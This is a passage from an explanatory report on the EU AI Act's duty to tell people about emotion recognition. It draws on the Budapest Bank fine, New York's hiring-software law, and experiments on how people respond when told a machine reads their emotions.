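| AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | The deployer | Instructions for use | Accuracy, and performance for specific groups where appropriate |

Only the last rule in the table requires a provider to disclose how accurate its software is, and the provider must tell the organisation that uses the software.

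### The Hungarian bank

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, required Budapest Bank to tell callers that it analysed their emotions from recorded calls. According to the Hungarian data protection authority's summary, republished by the EDPB, the bank gave callers no information about this use of their recordings and had no technical means of letting them object. The authority learned of the analysis during another procedure and opened its own investigation in 2021.

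The bank's own impact assessment had concluded that the analysis posed a high risk to people's fundamental rights. The protective measures it listed, including information for customers and a right to object, existed only on paper, and the authority found that the bank had planned and carried on the processing knowing this. Customers did get a privacy notice, but according to William Fry's *Hungarian data protection authority issues largest fine to date to a bank*, it did not mention that AI analysed their voices or why.

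The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so lawfully. Lewis Silkin adds that the bank also had to limit its processing of employees' data to what was necessary and inform employees properly.

William Fry notes that the authority did not consider analysing recorded calls unlawful in itself. With a valid legal basis, a proper notice and a way to object, the bank might have been able to continue. Its customers would then have known about the software, but nothing in the published summary suggests the bank would have had to tell them how often the "angry" callers at the top of the list were not angry. The authority did observe that AI results are difficult to confirm and may be biased.

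This is one case. The best evidence would be a count of all the companies that analysed voices without saying so, but nobody outside those companies can make one. Callers can't tell whether software will analyse the recording later that night, so they have little reason to complain. The GDPR lets a customer ask a company for all the data it holds about her, but this bank kept the results for only 45 days. If she asked two months after her call, her emotion score would already have been deleted.

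### New York City's hiring law

Researchers can check compliance with Local Law 144 because employers have to publish the required information. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for a bias audit and a notice to applicants. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

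Most of the other employers may still have obeyed the law. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does so. An employer may have posted no notice because it doesn't use such software, because it decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or because it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because someone who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has complied.

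Researchers can't calculate a compliance rate from the number of notices unless they also know how many employers use software that the law covers. In an invented example, they check 400 employers and find 16 notices. If 20 of the 400 use such software, the compliance rate is 80 percent. If 200 do, it is 8 percent.

Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the software treats groups fairly. It could also mean that employers with worse results concluded that the law didn't apply to them, or stopped using the software.

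The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, about three quarters of their calls about hiring software went to the wrong place.

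Low penalties may contribute to the problem. A first violation costs an employer at most $500, and later ones at most $1,500 each. The AI Act's maximum fine is much higher, which gives large companies a stronger reason to comply if they expect the authorities to detect violations.

Local Law 144 concerns hiring software of every kind, much of which only scores CVs, so its results can't be used as an estimate for emotion inference. They are better evidence about laws under which companies decide whether they are covered, applicants can't see the software, and regulators wait for complaints. People can't see the software under Article 50(3) either, and enforcement will probably depend partly on complaints, although authorities can also investigate on their own initiative. Article 50(3) leaves companies less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, because every deployer of an emotion recognition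 system has to give notice, however small a part the system plays in a decision. A company could still decide that its software detects raised voices rather than anger, or that it analyses only words.

### The first four months of Article 50(3)

On 31 July 2026 the Commission confirmed that enforcement of the new transparency rules would begin on 2 August (Angene 2026, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*). By early December, no survey appeared to have measured how many deployers of emotion inference were giving notice, and no fine under Article 50(3) appeared to be public. Four months is a short time for either a survey or a fine. Investigations take longer, and the Hungarian authority opened a case in 2021 that it did not decide until February 2022.

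A survey like the one in New York would have the same problem in the EU. Researchers could phone 400 companies and count the greetings that mention emotion analysis, but they wouldn't know how many of the rest use it. The public database won't solve this in 2027, because providers must register their systems there but private companies that use them generally don't have to.

Regulators could find out more easily than researchers how many companies tell callers that software is analysing their voices. A market surveillance authority could ask the suppliers of voice-analysis software for their customer lists, phone each customer's public line and check whether callers hear a notice. Researchers without such powers could recruit volunteers to call companies, request all the data held about them under the GDPR, and compare the answers with what they heard on the phone. The volunteers would have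 to send their requests soon after the calls, before companies like Budapest Bank delete the scores.

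## What people believe and do when told a machine is reading their emotions

A caller told that software is analysing her emotions may believe the result, change how she speaks or ignore the notice. Researchers have studied all three responses, but mostly with heart monitors, job applications and website terms rather than emotion notices. Some studies recorded what people did, while others asked what they thought or expected to do, which is weaker evidence because people often predict their own behaviour badly.

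### False heartbeats

In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students pictures of semi-nude women and played them what they believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds were recordings, and their speed changed during half of the pictures. The students rated those pictures as more attractive than the others, whether the heartbeat had sped up or slowed down. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972) summarises Valins's claim that believing one's heartbeat is changing is enough to affect behaviour, whatever the heart is doing.

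One explanation is that students who thought they heard their hearts react searched the picture for a reason and found one. *False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) examined another possibility, that participants guessed what the experimenter wanted and acted accordingly. Earlier researchers had argued that five seconds was too short to search a picture, yet Beck and colleagues found the effect with five seconds of feedback. They then tried 17 variations, using pictures of people or tourist scenery and feedback about heart rate, about blinking or none at all. The usual effect appeared in many versions that did not seem to fit the original explanation. Some of the effect Valins measured may therefore have come from participants trying to please the experimenter.

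False feedback has a less certain effect on strong feelings. Valins and a colleague had reported that people became less afraid of snakes after hearing a fake heartbeat that suggested snakes left them calm. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* partly repeated this work, adding a group with no treatment and a group who heard that snakes did affect them. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. *False autonomic feedback*, by Parkinson and Colgan, used only mildly pleasant or unpleasant pictures of animals. When a tone rose in pitch during a picture, people generally rated the pleasant animals as more pleasant and the unpleasant ones as more unpleasant.

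If a machine's verdict can change what people report feeling, it is most likely to do so when the feeling is weak or unclear. A caller who isn't sure whether she is annoyed or just tired is more like the people looking at animal pictures than like someone who is terrified of snakes.

### Believing a random mood meter

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. As they typed, a gauge moved on the screen, captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, each longer word moved the gauge up or down at random, with a slight drift in one direction.

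The participants gave the gauge a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate. Several had tested it by adding happy words, but this did not expose it. One participant saw the gauge rise at "father" and "trust" and inferred that the algorithm associated both words with good things. Another excused a poor reading with "I did not give it enough to work with". A third accepted a gloomier reading than the text deserved because the week had been hard, as if the program had detected the feeling behind the words.

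The high ratings are weak evidence on their own. Springer and colleagues call the experiment a small pilot. They recruited the first four participants through their own contacts and changed the gauge after each one. A gauge that drifts in a random direction will match the mood of a one-sided text about half the time, so some participants probably saw a reading that looked right. The excuses are better evidence, because those participants noticed a mismatch and blamed themselves or reinterpreted it.

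*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger experiment with real sensor data. The researchers showed 64 people readings of their skin conductance and varied only how they described the readings. One group learned that higher readings meant "alert and engaged", another that they meant "stressed", and a third got no interpretation. The descriptions significantly influenced what participants said they felt. Some participants set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had hidden information about their emotions.

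Participants could hardly have caught the mistake from the readings, since skin conductance responses rise by about the same amount in happiness and in fear. The varied descriptions are good evidence that the label caused the difference. But the outcome was self-reported, so a few participants may have been going along with the researchers, as in Valins's experiment.

This result complicates the testing of emotion software, because once people have seen the software's inference, their own reports are no longer an independent check on it. A company that shows customers the label "stressed" and then asks whether they felt stressed will overestimate the software's accuracy, so it should ask before showing the label.

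### When people trust themselves instead

People don't always defer to the machine. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of inaccurate smartwatch data, found that users who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch. Even so, readings that were worse than how they felt sometimes worried them. Some users felt better after an unexpectedly good reading, while a few felt their bad mood had been dismissed. The sample was small, and the researchers ask others to check the result.

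*Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) reports an experiment in which a dashboard showed people the emotions that software had inferred from their contributions to online conversations. Four participants said the dashboard did not match what they felt. The software tended to report negative emotions whenever somebody discussed a negative topic, even calmly, and such errors led people to disregard it. People could recognise the pattern in these errors, whereas users of the random gauge saw a pattern where there was none.

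In all of these experiments, people could see the machine's conclusion. A caller who is told only that emotion inference is in use never sees her score, so she can neither defer to it nor notice when it is wrong. The false-feedback experiments therefore apply more to watches, apps and the clerk reading the screen than to the caller. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes an art installation that illustrates the caller's side. A camera measures the curve of a visitor's smile, and the installation displays a verdict along with a fixed caption reading "91% happiness". Shen collected no data from visitors and leaves open whether repeatedly seeing such verdicts changes how people perceive their own emotions.

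### How people present themselves to an AI assessor

Telling people about an AI assessment can change their behaviour even if nobody sees a score. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found across 12 studies with 13,342 participants that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they learn that an AI, rather than a person, will assess them.

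The studies differ in how close they come to real behaviour. In some, participants imagined an application and described how they would approach a task, while in others they had something to gain. The table shows average scores for the first two studies and medians for the last.

| Situation | Participants | What the researchers recorded | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined college application | 513 | Stated agreement with analytical statements, from 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 |
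| Job advertisement on the freelancing site Upwork | 278 | Self-description in a real application, from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 |
| Application to join a paid research pool | 1,789 | Ranking of eight attributes, where a lower sum is more analytical | 16 | 18 |

The ranking task is the best evidence of behaviour. Participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, knowing that their ranking would decide whether they got into the pool. The researchers added up the ranks of the analytical attributes, so the sum could range from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom), with 18 for an even mixture. The median was 18 among people who expected a human assessor and 16 among those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

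The difference is small for any one person. If we pick one participant from each group at random, the one who expected an algorithm will have the more analytical ranking about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the notice had no effect. The Upwork result is weaker evidence because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment of freelancers to the two advertisements.

Another of the studies measured how people describe themselves when nobody is assessing them. On the seven-point scale, participants with no assessor scored 5.42, those with a human assessor 5.60 and those with an AI assessor 5.85. Both kinds of assessor changed how people described themselves, and the AI's effect was more than twice as large. Participants came back at least four days later, and many of them got a different assessor. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer had accepted only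 people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of these people's results would probably have changed even with the same kind of assessor both times, because few people give identical answers twice.

### What people think the AI wants

Goergen and colleagues attribute the change to a popular belief that AI values analysis and neglects emotion. In one experiment, they tried to weaken this belief by having some participants write down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants then ranked the analytical attributes about as low as people who expected a human assessor did.

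In the next experiment, some participants read that it was wrong to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and had to write down why it might focus on them. They presented themselves as the least analytical, with a median sum of 21, compared with 20 for people who expected a person and 19 for those who simply expected an algorithm.

This is the behavioural evidence closest to an emotion notice. People adapted to what they thought the assessor was looking for, and a sentence or two was enough to reverse how they adapted. People notified that software is "recognising your emotions" are being told that emotions count, so if they respond in the same way, they will start to manage the emotions they show. However, none of the 12 studies involved emotion inference, and nearly all the participants were paid online survey-takers.

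Having a person make the final decision reduces the effect but does not remove it. Participants who were told that an AI would assess them first and a person would make the final decision had a median of 19, compared with 18 in the AI group and 20 in the human group. Goergen and colleagues also cite experiments by Suen and Hung in which some designs of AI interview increased faking and others decreased it. How a notice is worded and presented may therefore matter as much as whether one is given.

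### Smiling for the software

Some workers who know that software is monitoring their emotions describe hiding them. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew that their employers had used emotion inference on them. One of the six was a teacher whose face and tone of voice were analysed during remote lessons. She controlled her expressions and lowered her voice to keep the software from inferring that she was stressed or upset, for instance when she disagreed with an automated lesson plan. Her employer used the results to coach teachers and warned that those who did not express themselves "the right way" might lose their jobs.

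Sociologists use the term "emotional labour" for the work of showing the feelings a job demands, as when a flight attendant stays cheerful with a rude passenger. Roemmich and colleagues found that their interviewees also hid feelings to protect their privacy. People can keep disagreement private by not showing it on their faces, and software that claims to detect hidden feelings threatens that protection.

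Being informed did not give these workers much choice. One interviewee worked at a call centre that asked staff to sign a document consenting to camera monitoring, and everybody understood that they could lose their jobs if they refused. A colleague who would not sign had to leave. The interviewee said the monitoring also used up energy that people could have put into their work.

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) reports how 395 American adults answered open-ended questions. Some expected to conform by performing emotional labour, while others expected to refuse. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (UMSI News, University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) describes a participant who thought that knowing about the analysis would itself be bad for their mental health.

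All of this is self-reported. The six workers who had experienced monitoring described what they had done, which is better evidence than a guess about what they would do, but nobody compared their faces before and after they learned of the monitoring. The interview study, with 15 people, shows that some people mask their emotions and why, but it can't show how common masking is.

### How masking changes the signal

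Suppose an employer, in a country that allows it, uses software to measure morale by counting how often staff smile. In this invented example, the software examines 1,000 shifts, and the worker is unhappy in 300 of them. Before the staff know about the software, they smile in 60 percent of the contented shifts and 20 percent of the unhappy ones. After the employer tells them, everybody makes an effort to smile, and the rates rise to 90 and 85 percent, though nobody feels any different.

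| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contented shifts with a smile | 420 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Unhappy shifts with a smile | 60 of 300 | 255 of 300 |
| All shifts with a smile | 48 percent | 88.5 percent |
| Share of smiling shifts in which the worker was unhappy | 12.5 percent | 29 percent |

Before the notice, only one smiling worker in eight was unhappy, compared with three in ten workers overall. Afterwards, smiling workers were almost as likely to be unhappy as workers overall. The software may have detected smiles perfectly both times, but the link between smiling and feeling had weakened.

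The averages also become less reliable, because the notice has changed the error rates. The employer would see smiles nearly double and could conclude that morale had risen sharply. Similarly, a bank that compared its callers' anger in July 2026 with that in September would be comparing people who had heard no notice with people who had.

People won't always try to look happy. If a bank like Budapest Bank tells customers that it calls back the angry ones, a calm caller who wants a quick answer has a reason to sound furious. Customers who stay polite would then move down the list.

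Monitoring can also change signals that people can't easily control. The call-centre worker in Roemmich and colleagues' study described constant worry while the cameras were on, and another interviewee expected that monitoring would make her angry and raise her blood pressure. A sensor would record these reactions along with any others, so the employer might be measuring how people feel about the sensor.

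These changes also make laboratory scores less useful. If a developer trains software on people who had no reason to hide their feelings, its accuracy on people who have just heard a notice is unknown. The developer would need to test it on people who know that it infers their emotions and who want a particular result.

### Unread terms and bolder advisers

A notice can't affect what people believe or do if they miss it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Those who opened it spent little more than a minute on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service included one clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment and another allowing the company to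 share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses.

The study measured what students actually did, though they may have taken less care because they knew they were in a study. It supports the European Commission's view that a line buried in the terms of use is not enough. It is much weaker evidence about a sentence at the start of a phone call, which takes a few seconds and which callers can't scroll past. But people who have heard many greetings about call recording may stop listening before the new part begins. Those who do hear it may not understand it, and could easily take "emotion recognition" to mean that the clerk will be attentive to their feelings.

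Disclosure can also cause a more surprising problem by changing the behaviour of the people who make it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate answers. Others acted as advisers, who got a better look at the jar and sent the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, but others earned more when the estimates were high, which gave them a reason to mislead.

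Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested higher values. When the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to the estimators, the advisers exaggerated even more. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate, and they ended up worse off than if nobody had told them. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel that a warning entitles them to be biased.

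We can only speculate about whether a bank would react this way. A manager who has told callers that the software is often wrong might feel freer to act on its labels because everybody had been warned. But the advisers in the experiment were choosing how far to mislead somebody, whereas software produces the same label whatever callers are told. The comparison therefore fits people's decisions better than the software's output. For example, it applies to a supplier deciding how boldly to advertise or a supervisor deciding how much weight to give a score.

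### What people say about emotion inference

Nazanin Andalibi's research group at the University of Michigan has done much of the work on what people think about machines inferring their emotions. Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed 13 American social media users in the summer of 2019 for *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, and asked them to imagine that a site they used had inferred their emotions from their posts. The participants gave stated opinions about a hypothetical case, and the group was small, with only one person who identified as a man and a majority who had degrees.

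Some participants assumed that the inferences would be accurate because companies have so much data. Others doubted it because posts show only part of a person's life or because people edit how they present themselves online. Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted the inferences to be accurate. One said, "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it", while another would have been upset if software took a joke about her child literally and inferred that she was a bad parent.

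A validity disclosure, which states how often the software is wrong, may therefore not put people on their guard. Someone who mainly fears that a machine will expose her private feelings could be relieved to learn that it often gets them wrong, and she might then worry less about a system that can still put her on a list of angry customers. Another participant made the opposite point, that people who don't know how the software works may simply trust that clever people built it.

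Nearly all participants wanted more transparency. They thought they would use it to post more carefully, delete posts or leave a platform. One warned that companies can tell people things "to make you feel better" and wanted proof as well. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's study of students is a reason to be cautious about the other answers, because people who sincerely want information in an interview may still skip it when they are trying to join a website.

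Larger surveys show that the unease is widespread. In 2025 Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber reported on a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States, covering 11 settings that included health care, cars, border control and children's toys. According to UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in all of them, though highest in health care. Respondents were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness or surprise than with it detecting other emotions.

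The press release says minorities were significantly less comfortable, but then reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. The second statement is probably closer to the data because it is more specific. Andalibi also uses the findings to argue for regulation, but low comfort alone does not settle what the law should do.

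British adults have similar worries. In a representative sample of 2,068, large majorities were concerned that emotional AI could manipulate them (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2024). None of these surveys can show what people would do after being notified. Someone uncomfortable with a bank inferring her emotions may still stay on the line because she needs to replace a lost card.

### The missing experiment

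None of these experiments tested the kind of notice that Article 50(3) requires or a validity disclosure. The duty has applied only since August 2026, so a study of it could be under way or newly finished. Until one appears, claims about how Europeans respond to these notices are extrapolated from experiments involving heartbeats, job applications and jars of coins.

*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) comes closest to testing a validity disclosure. Participants used a working system that inferred emotion from their writing, and the researchers varied how much the system showed them about how it worked. Seeing more made some participants think the system was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. The researchers chose emotion partly because people know their own feelings and can compare them with the machine's reading. But explaining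 how a system works is different from stating how often it fails, and callers who never see their scores can't compare them with their feelings.

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked people to judge short descriptions of emotion inference for 14 purposes. The descriptions assumed consent and confidentiality, which makes the purposes easier to compare but means the study can't show whether telling people about the inference makes any difference.

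A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could set up a customer-service line, give every caller the same problem to solve, and randomly assign callers to hear an ordinary greeting, a bare notice or a validity disclosure. They could record the voices and, before anyone saw a score, ask callers what they felt, what they remembered of the greeting and how accurate they thought the software was. Comparing the recordings with the callers' reports would show whether a notice changed what people felt, how they sounded or both.

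Goergen and colleagues calculated that they needed 506 participants across two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Three groups of the same size would take about 760 participants. The difference between a bare notice and a validity disclosure may be smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

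Disputes would be the hardest outcome to study because few people make them. If 1 percent of callers challenged their label after a bare notice and 2 percent after a validity disclosure, researchers would need about 2,300 callers in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A bank with a busy phone line handles that many in a few days.

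## Which harms a notice can reach when the inference is wrong

Even if every caller heard and remembered a notice, the worried customer on a bad line would still end up on the bank's list of angry people. A notice ends the secrecy, but a wrong label harms people whether or not they know about the software. What a notice can achieve therefore depends on whether the harm comes from the secrecy or from the label.

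### The argument for relying on notice

Someone who wants to rely on notice, instead of testing or banning the software, needs four things to be true:

1. People see the notice and understand it.
2. They can judge what the inference is worth.
3. They can refuse it at a cost they can bear.
4. The harm comes from not knowing about the inference.

If all four hold, informed people will avoid the inferences that would hurt them, and the law needs to do little else. American privacy practice has long relied on similar reasoning. Companies post a notice and treat customers who keep doing business with them as having agreed to it.

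People often don't see notices, as the students who overlooked a clause about their first-born child showed. Lemley's *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* puts much of the blame on companies, because the law let them make sure that customers got neither notice nor consent. If that is right, better rules can help, and a notice spoken at the start of a call is hard to hide. It is harder to give people a correct understanding, because a caller who hears that software "recognises emotions" understands the words but learns something false.

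A bare notice also gives a caller no way to judge the inference. EU data protection law does not require organisations to tell people which emotion the software detected, according to *EU law and emotion data* (2023), so unless she asks for her data, she has no result to compare with her feelings. Letting people try the software may not be enough either. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, testing the emotion meter did not meaningfully change how accurate users thought it was.

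People who dislike all emotion inference can skip this step, because they would refuse an accurate system too. They need a way to refuse. A caller with a lost bank card can hang up, but she still needs a new card. Corren, a legal scholar, describes a "consent burden" that includes getting informed, deciding, and asserting one's rights in court afterwards. Employees have even less room to refuse. Corvite and colleagues surveyed American adults, one of whom called employees' consent "largely illusory". Only 3.5 percent of participants said they would refuse, for instance by quitting, while 7.6 percent expected to change their behaviour to suit the software. These percentages come from unprompted remarks in answers to open questions, so they undercount both groups.

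Suppose 800 of 1,000 callers take in a notice, 30 percent of those can judge the inference, and half of those can refuse without losing much. The notice then protects 120 of the 1,000 callers. A button that lets callers continue without the analysis would help more than better wording, but Article 50(3) doesn't require one.

The claim that the harm comes from not knowing is the weakest of the four. One test is whether the person would still be worse off if she had known everything. A man who learns that a camera has been reading his face in a shop may feel wronged mainly because nobody told him, but an applicant who loses a job because software misread her nervousness would have lost it even if she had known about the software.

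### Five harms and four remedies

The table shows how far a bare notice, a validity disclosure, a right to refuse the inference and a right to contest its result can each address the main harms.

| Harm | Bare notice | Validity disclosure | Right to refuse | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret observation | Ends the secrecy | Ends the secrecy | Ends the observation | No |
| Wrong decision about a job or complaint | No | Partly, if the decision-maker heeds it | Yes, if refusing carries no penalty | Yes, for people who learn of the decision |
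| Pressure to perform feelings | Can cause it | Unknown | Yes, if refusing carries no penalty | Hardly |
| Believing a false reading of oneself | No | Partly | Yes | Only for people who already doubt the reading |
| More errors for some groups | No | Only with figures for each group | Partly | One case at a time |

A bare notice, which only tells people that the software is in use, works best against secret observation. A bank customer who knows about the software can avoid arguing with her husband during a call. Telling her its error rate adds little, because the software monitors her even when its inferences are wrong. Letting her contest the result comes too late, because a bank that changes "angry" to "calm" still holds a record of her mood.

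For wrong decisions, a right to contest can help most, provided the person knows that there was a decision, knows that the label influenced it, and can reach somebody with the power to change it. To support this, Inoshita proposes that deployers make explicit which emotion the system attributed and with what confidence, how the person learns of it, and how she can correct it. Even then, corrections depend on people objecting. In the invented call centre, if 2 percent of the 95 wrongly flagged callers objected, about two flags would be corrected. The ten angry callers whom the software missed would have no label to dispute and wouldn't get a call back.

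Thirty-six percent of Corvite and colleagues' participants worried that employers would take wrong labels at face value, and a third feared unfair decisions such as being fired or denied a promotion. One imagined an employer who thinks an employee is suicidal "because a system saw them make a weird facial expression".

Telling people that software is reading their emotions can pressure them to perform feelings, since they wouldn't perform for a camera they didn't know about. A blog post by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, calls this "emotional choreography" and imagines customers smiling for discounts and students masking confusion. A disabled participant in Corvite and colleagues' survey expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", even alone in an office. If workers learn that the software is often wrong, some might stop performing, while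 others might try harder because it could misread their sincere expressions. Nobody seems to have tested which happens. A right to refuse monitoring works only if refusing doesn't draw attention, and if 18 of 20 colleagues agree to it, the other two stand out.

People risk believing a false reading mostly with watches, apps and workplace dashboards, which show them their results. A participant interviewed by Grill and Andalibi feared that a trusted prediction could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", especially for young people who are still learning to understand their feelings. A warning next to the reading might help, much as certainty about their own feelings protected some smartwatch users. A right to contest the reading hardly helps a person who believes it, because she sees nothing to contest.

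Errors that affect some groups more than others are the hardest for individuals to notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) includes in its analysis of AI incidents a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, which ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when the study controlled for how much they were smiling. Nobody knows what the players felt, so the study can't show how often the services were wrong, but feelings alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that remains after controlling for smiling. Both results are for 2018 software, and Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion feature.

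No single player could have found this by looking at his own score. The dialect speakers in the invented call centre, whom the software wrongly flagged six times as often as other callers, would each see only one mistake, and each successful complaint would fix only one label. Finding the pattern requires comparing the groups, so a validity disclosure has to give error rates for each group. Refusing protects the dialect speakers who do it, but their absence from the data could make the software look fairer than it is.

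### What a notice does for other people

The best case for notice is that it can be useful even if nearly everyone who hears it does nothing. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, accepts that people can't give meaningful consent to complicated uses of their data, but argues that this is an objection to consent and that disclosure is still valuable.

Suppose that one caller in 10,000 is a journalist, a union official or simply a stubborn person who will follow up on a strange sentence in a greeting. If a bank has 20,000 callers, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

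1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86 percent

Without a notice, unions and regulators have almost no chance of uncovering a wrong inference, because they have nothing to follow up. With a notice, they also know what to ask for. A union can demand the supplier's test results, and a regulator can request the impact assessment.

The Hungarian case shows that without notice, customers can't object to processing they have never heard of. The bank failed to give proper notice for years, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, and the data protection authority came across the analysis only by chance. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the fine, and that in the authority's view, customers who didn't know about the technology had also lost their other rights over their data.

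Having to give notice may also deter organisations from using the software. A manager who has to write "we analyse your voice for signs of anger" may decide that the software isn't worth the complaints. HireVue dropped facial analysis partly because of public concern, though this followed years of outside criticism rather than a legal duty to disclose the analysis. Deterrence works best on organisations that care about their reputation with the people they analyse, and a landlord with a long waiting list may not.

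This benefit could wear off if every greeting mentions emotion analysis, because customers will no longer learn anything new from the sentence. They may also mistake a familiar notice for a sign that somebody has approved the software.

### Telling people how often it is wrong

A validity disclosure for the invented call centre might read: "Software estimates from your voice whether you are angry. When it flags a caller, it is wrong about seven times in ten. It makes more mistakes with some dialects." A bank would be reluctant to play this to its customers, who could fairly ask why it uses a reading that is so often wrong.

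Disclosure is valuable mainly because a deployer that truthfully says its emotion readings are unreliable weakens its own reason for acting on them. It would then have to find a better system, limit how it uses the results, or explain why frequent errors don't matter.

A deployer that discloses its software's error rate can sometimes explain why it uses the software anyway. In the example, 5 percent of all callers are angry, compared with 30 percent of those the software flags. A bank that can make 135 courtesy calls will reach about six times as many angry customers by following the flags as by phoning people at random, and an unnecessary call takes only a few minutes of a calm customer's time. With the same error rate, a flag would be an indefensible reason to dismiss a clerk. The disclosure therefore weakens the deployer's case only where the stakes are too high for the error rate, which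 is also where people most need it to.

The effect depends on reporting the error rate honestly, and there are several ways to make it look better than it is. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) describes a promising method for forecasting emotions in a dialogue, in which the system makes no prediction when it is too unsure. The method has a statistical guarantee on the average error across dialogues, but, as the paper points out, this doesn't limit the error among the predictions the system actually makes. In an invented example, a system that declines to label 800 of 1,000 calls and gets 60 of the other 200 wrong has mislabelled 6 percent of all calls but 30 percent of those it labelled. A caller labelled angry needs the second number. The paper also recommends telling people that they are being monitored and having a person review predictions with serious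 consequences.

A duty to disclose may also discourage testing. *EU law and emotion data* argues that the GDPR's accuracy principle covers inferred emotions, and cites a test of classifiers that were right between 48 and 62 percent of the time. A company that published such a figure for its own system would give its customers evidence for a complaint, while a company that had never tested its software could truthfully say it didn't know how accurate it was. A duty to disclose validity therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test.

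### Proof before use

A stricter rule would bar organisations from acting on emotion labels until someone had shown that the labels were valid for that purpose. A bank would have to check its labels against what callers say they felt. To measure the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points, it would need answers from about 320 flagged callers. At the example's rate of 135 flags per 1,000 calls, that would take roughly 2,400 calls, and more to allow for callers who don't answer and for each group the bank wants to check separately.

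The required accuracy could rise with the stakes, so that a courtesy call would need less proof than a decision about a job. A notice rule leaves each caller to work out whether to trust the software, whereas an accuracy rule would require the organisation that benefits from it to show that the software deserves trust.

A supplier that claims to know what callers feel must have some grounds for the claim, and the most obvious is that the software's results agree with callers' own reports. The supplier could object that nobody can prove software infers emotions correctly, because no perfect measure of emotion exists and people's own reports are fallible, so the rule is in effect a ban. But if it can't show even that agreement, it could still sell the software as a detector of raised voices, which is easy to test.

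Choosing the categories is a harder problem. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) traces many failures of emotion recognition to how datasets define emotion, for example by counting frustration as anger. The bank would repeat that mistake in its own test if it asked callers only whether they were angry. Letting callers describe the feeling in their own words first would reveal the mistake, though somebody would then have to sort the answers.

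Proof that the readings are valid also goes out of date as the equipment, the customers and their behaviour change, so the bank would have to repeat the work. A large bank can afford this more easily than a small shop. Even a valid reading can serve a bad purpose, since a company could use an accurate anger score to find out which customers will put up with poor service.

### Bans

Many campaigners want to go further. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* argues that the tools lack scientific support, work less well for some groups and let people in power control students and employees in detail. Amnesty International (2025) asked the Dutch authorities to prohibit emotion recognition in every context where human rights are at stake, a much wider ban than the EU's, which covers workplaces and education. MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is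 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority called the technology "dubious and risky" but asked for strict regulation.

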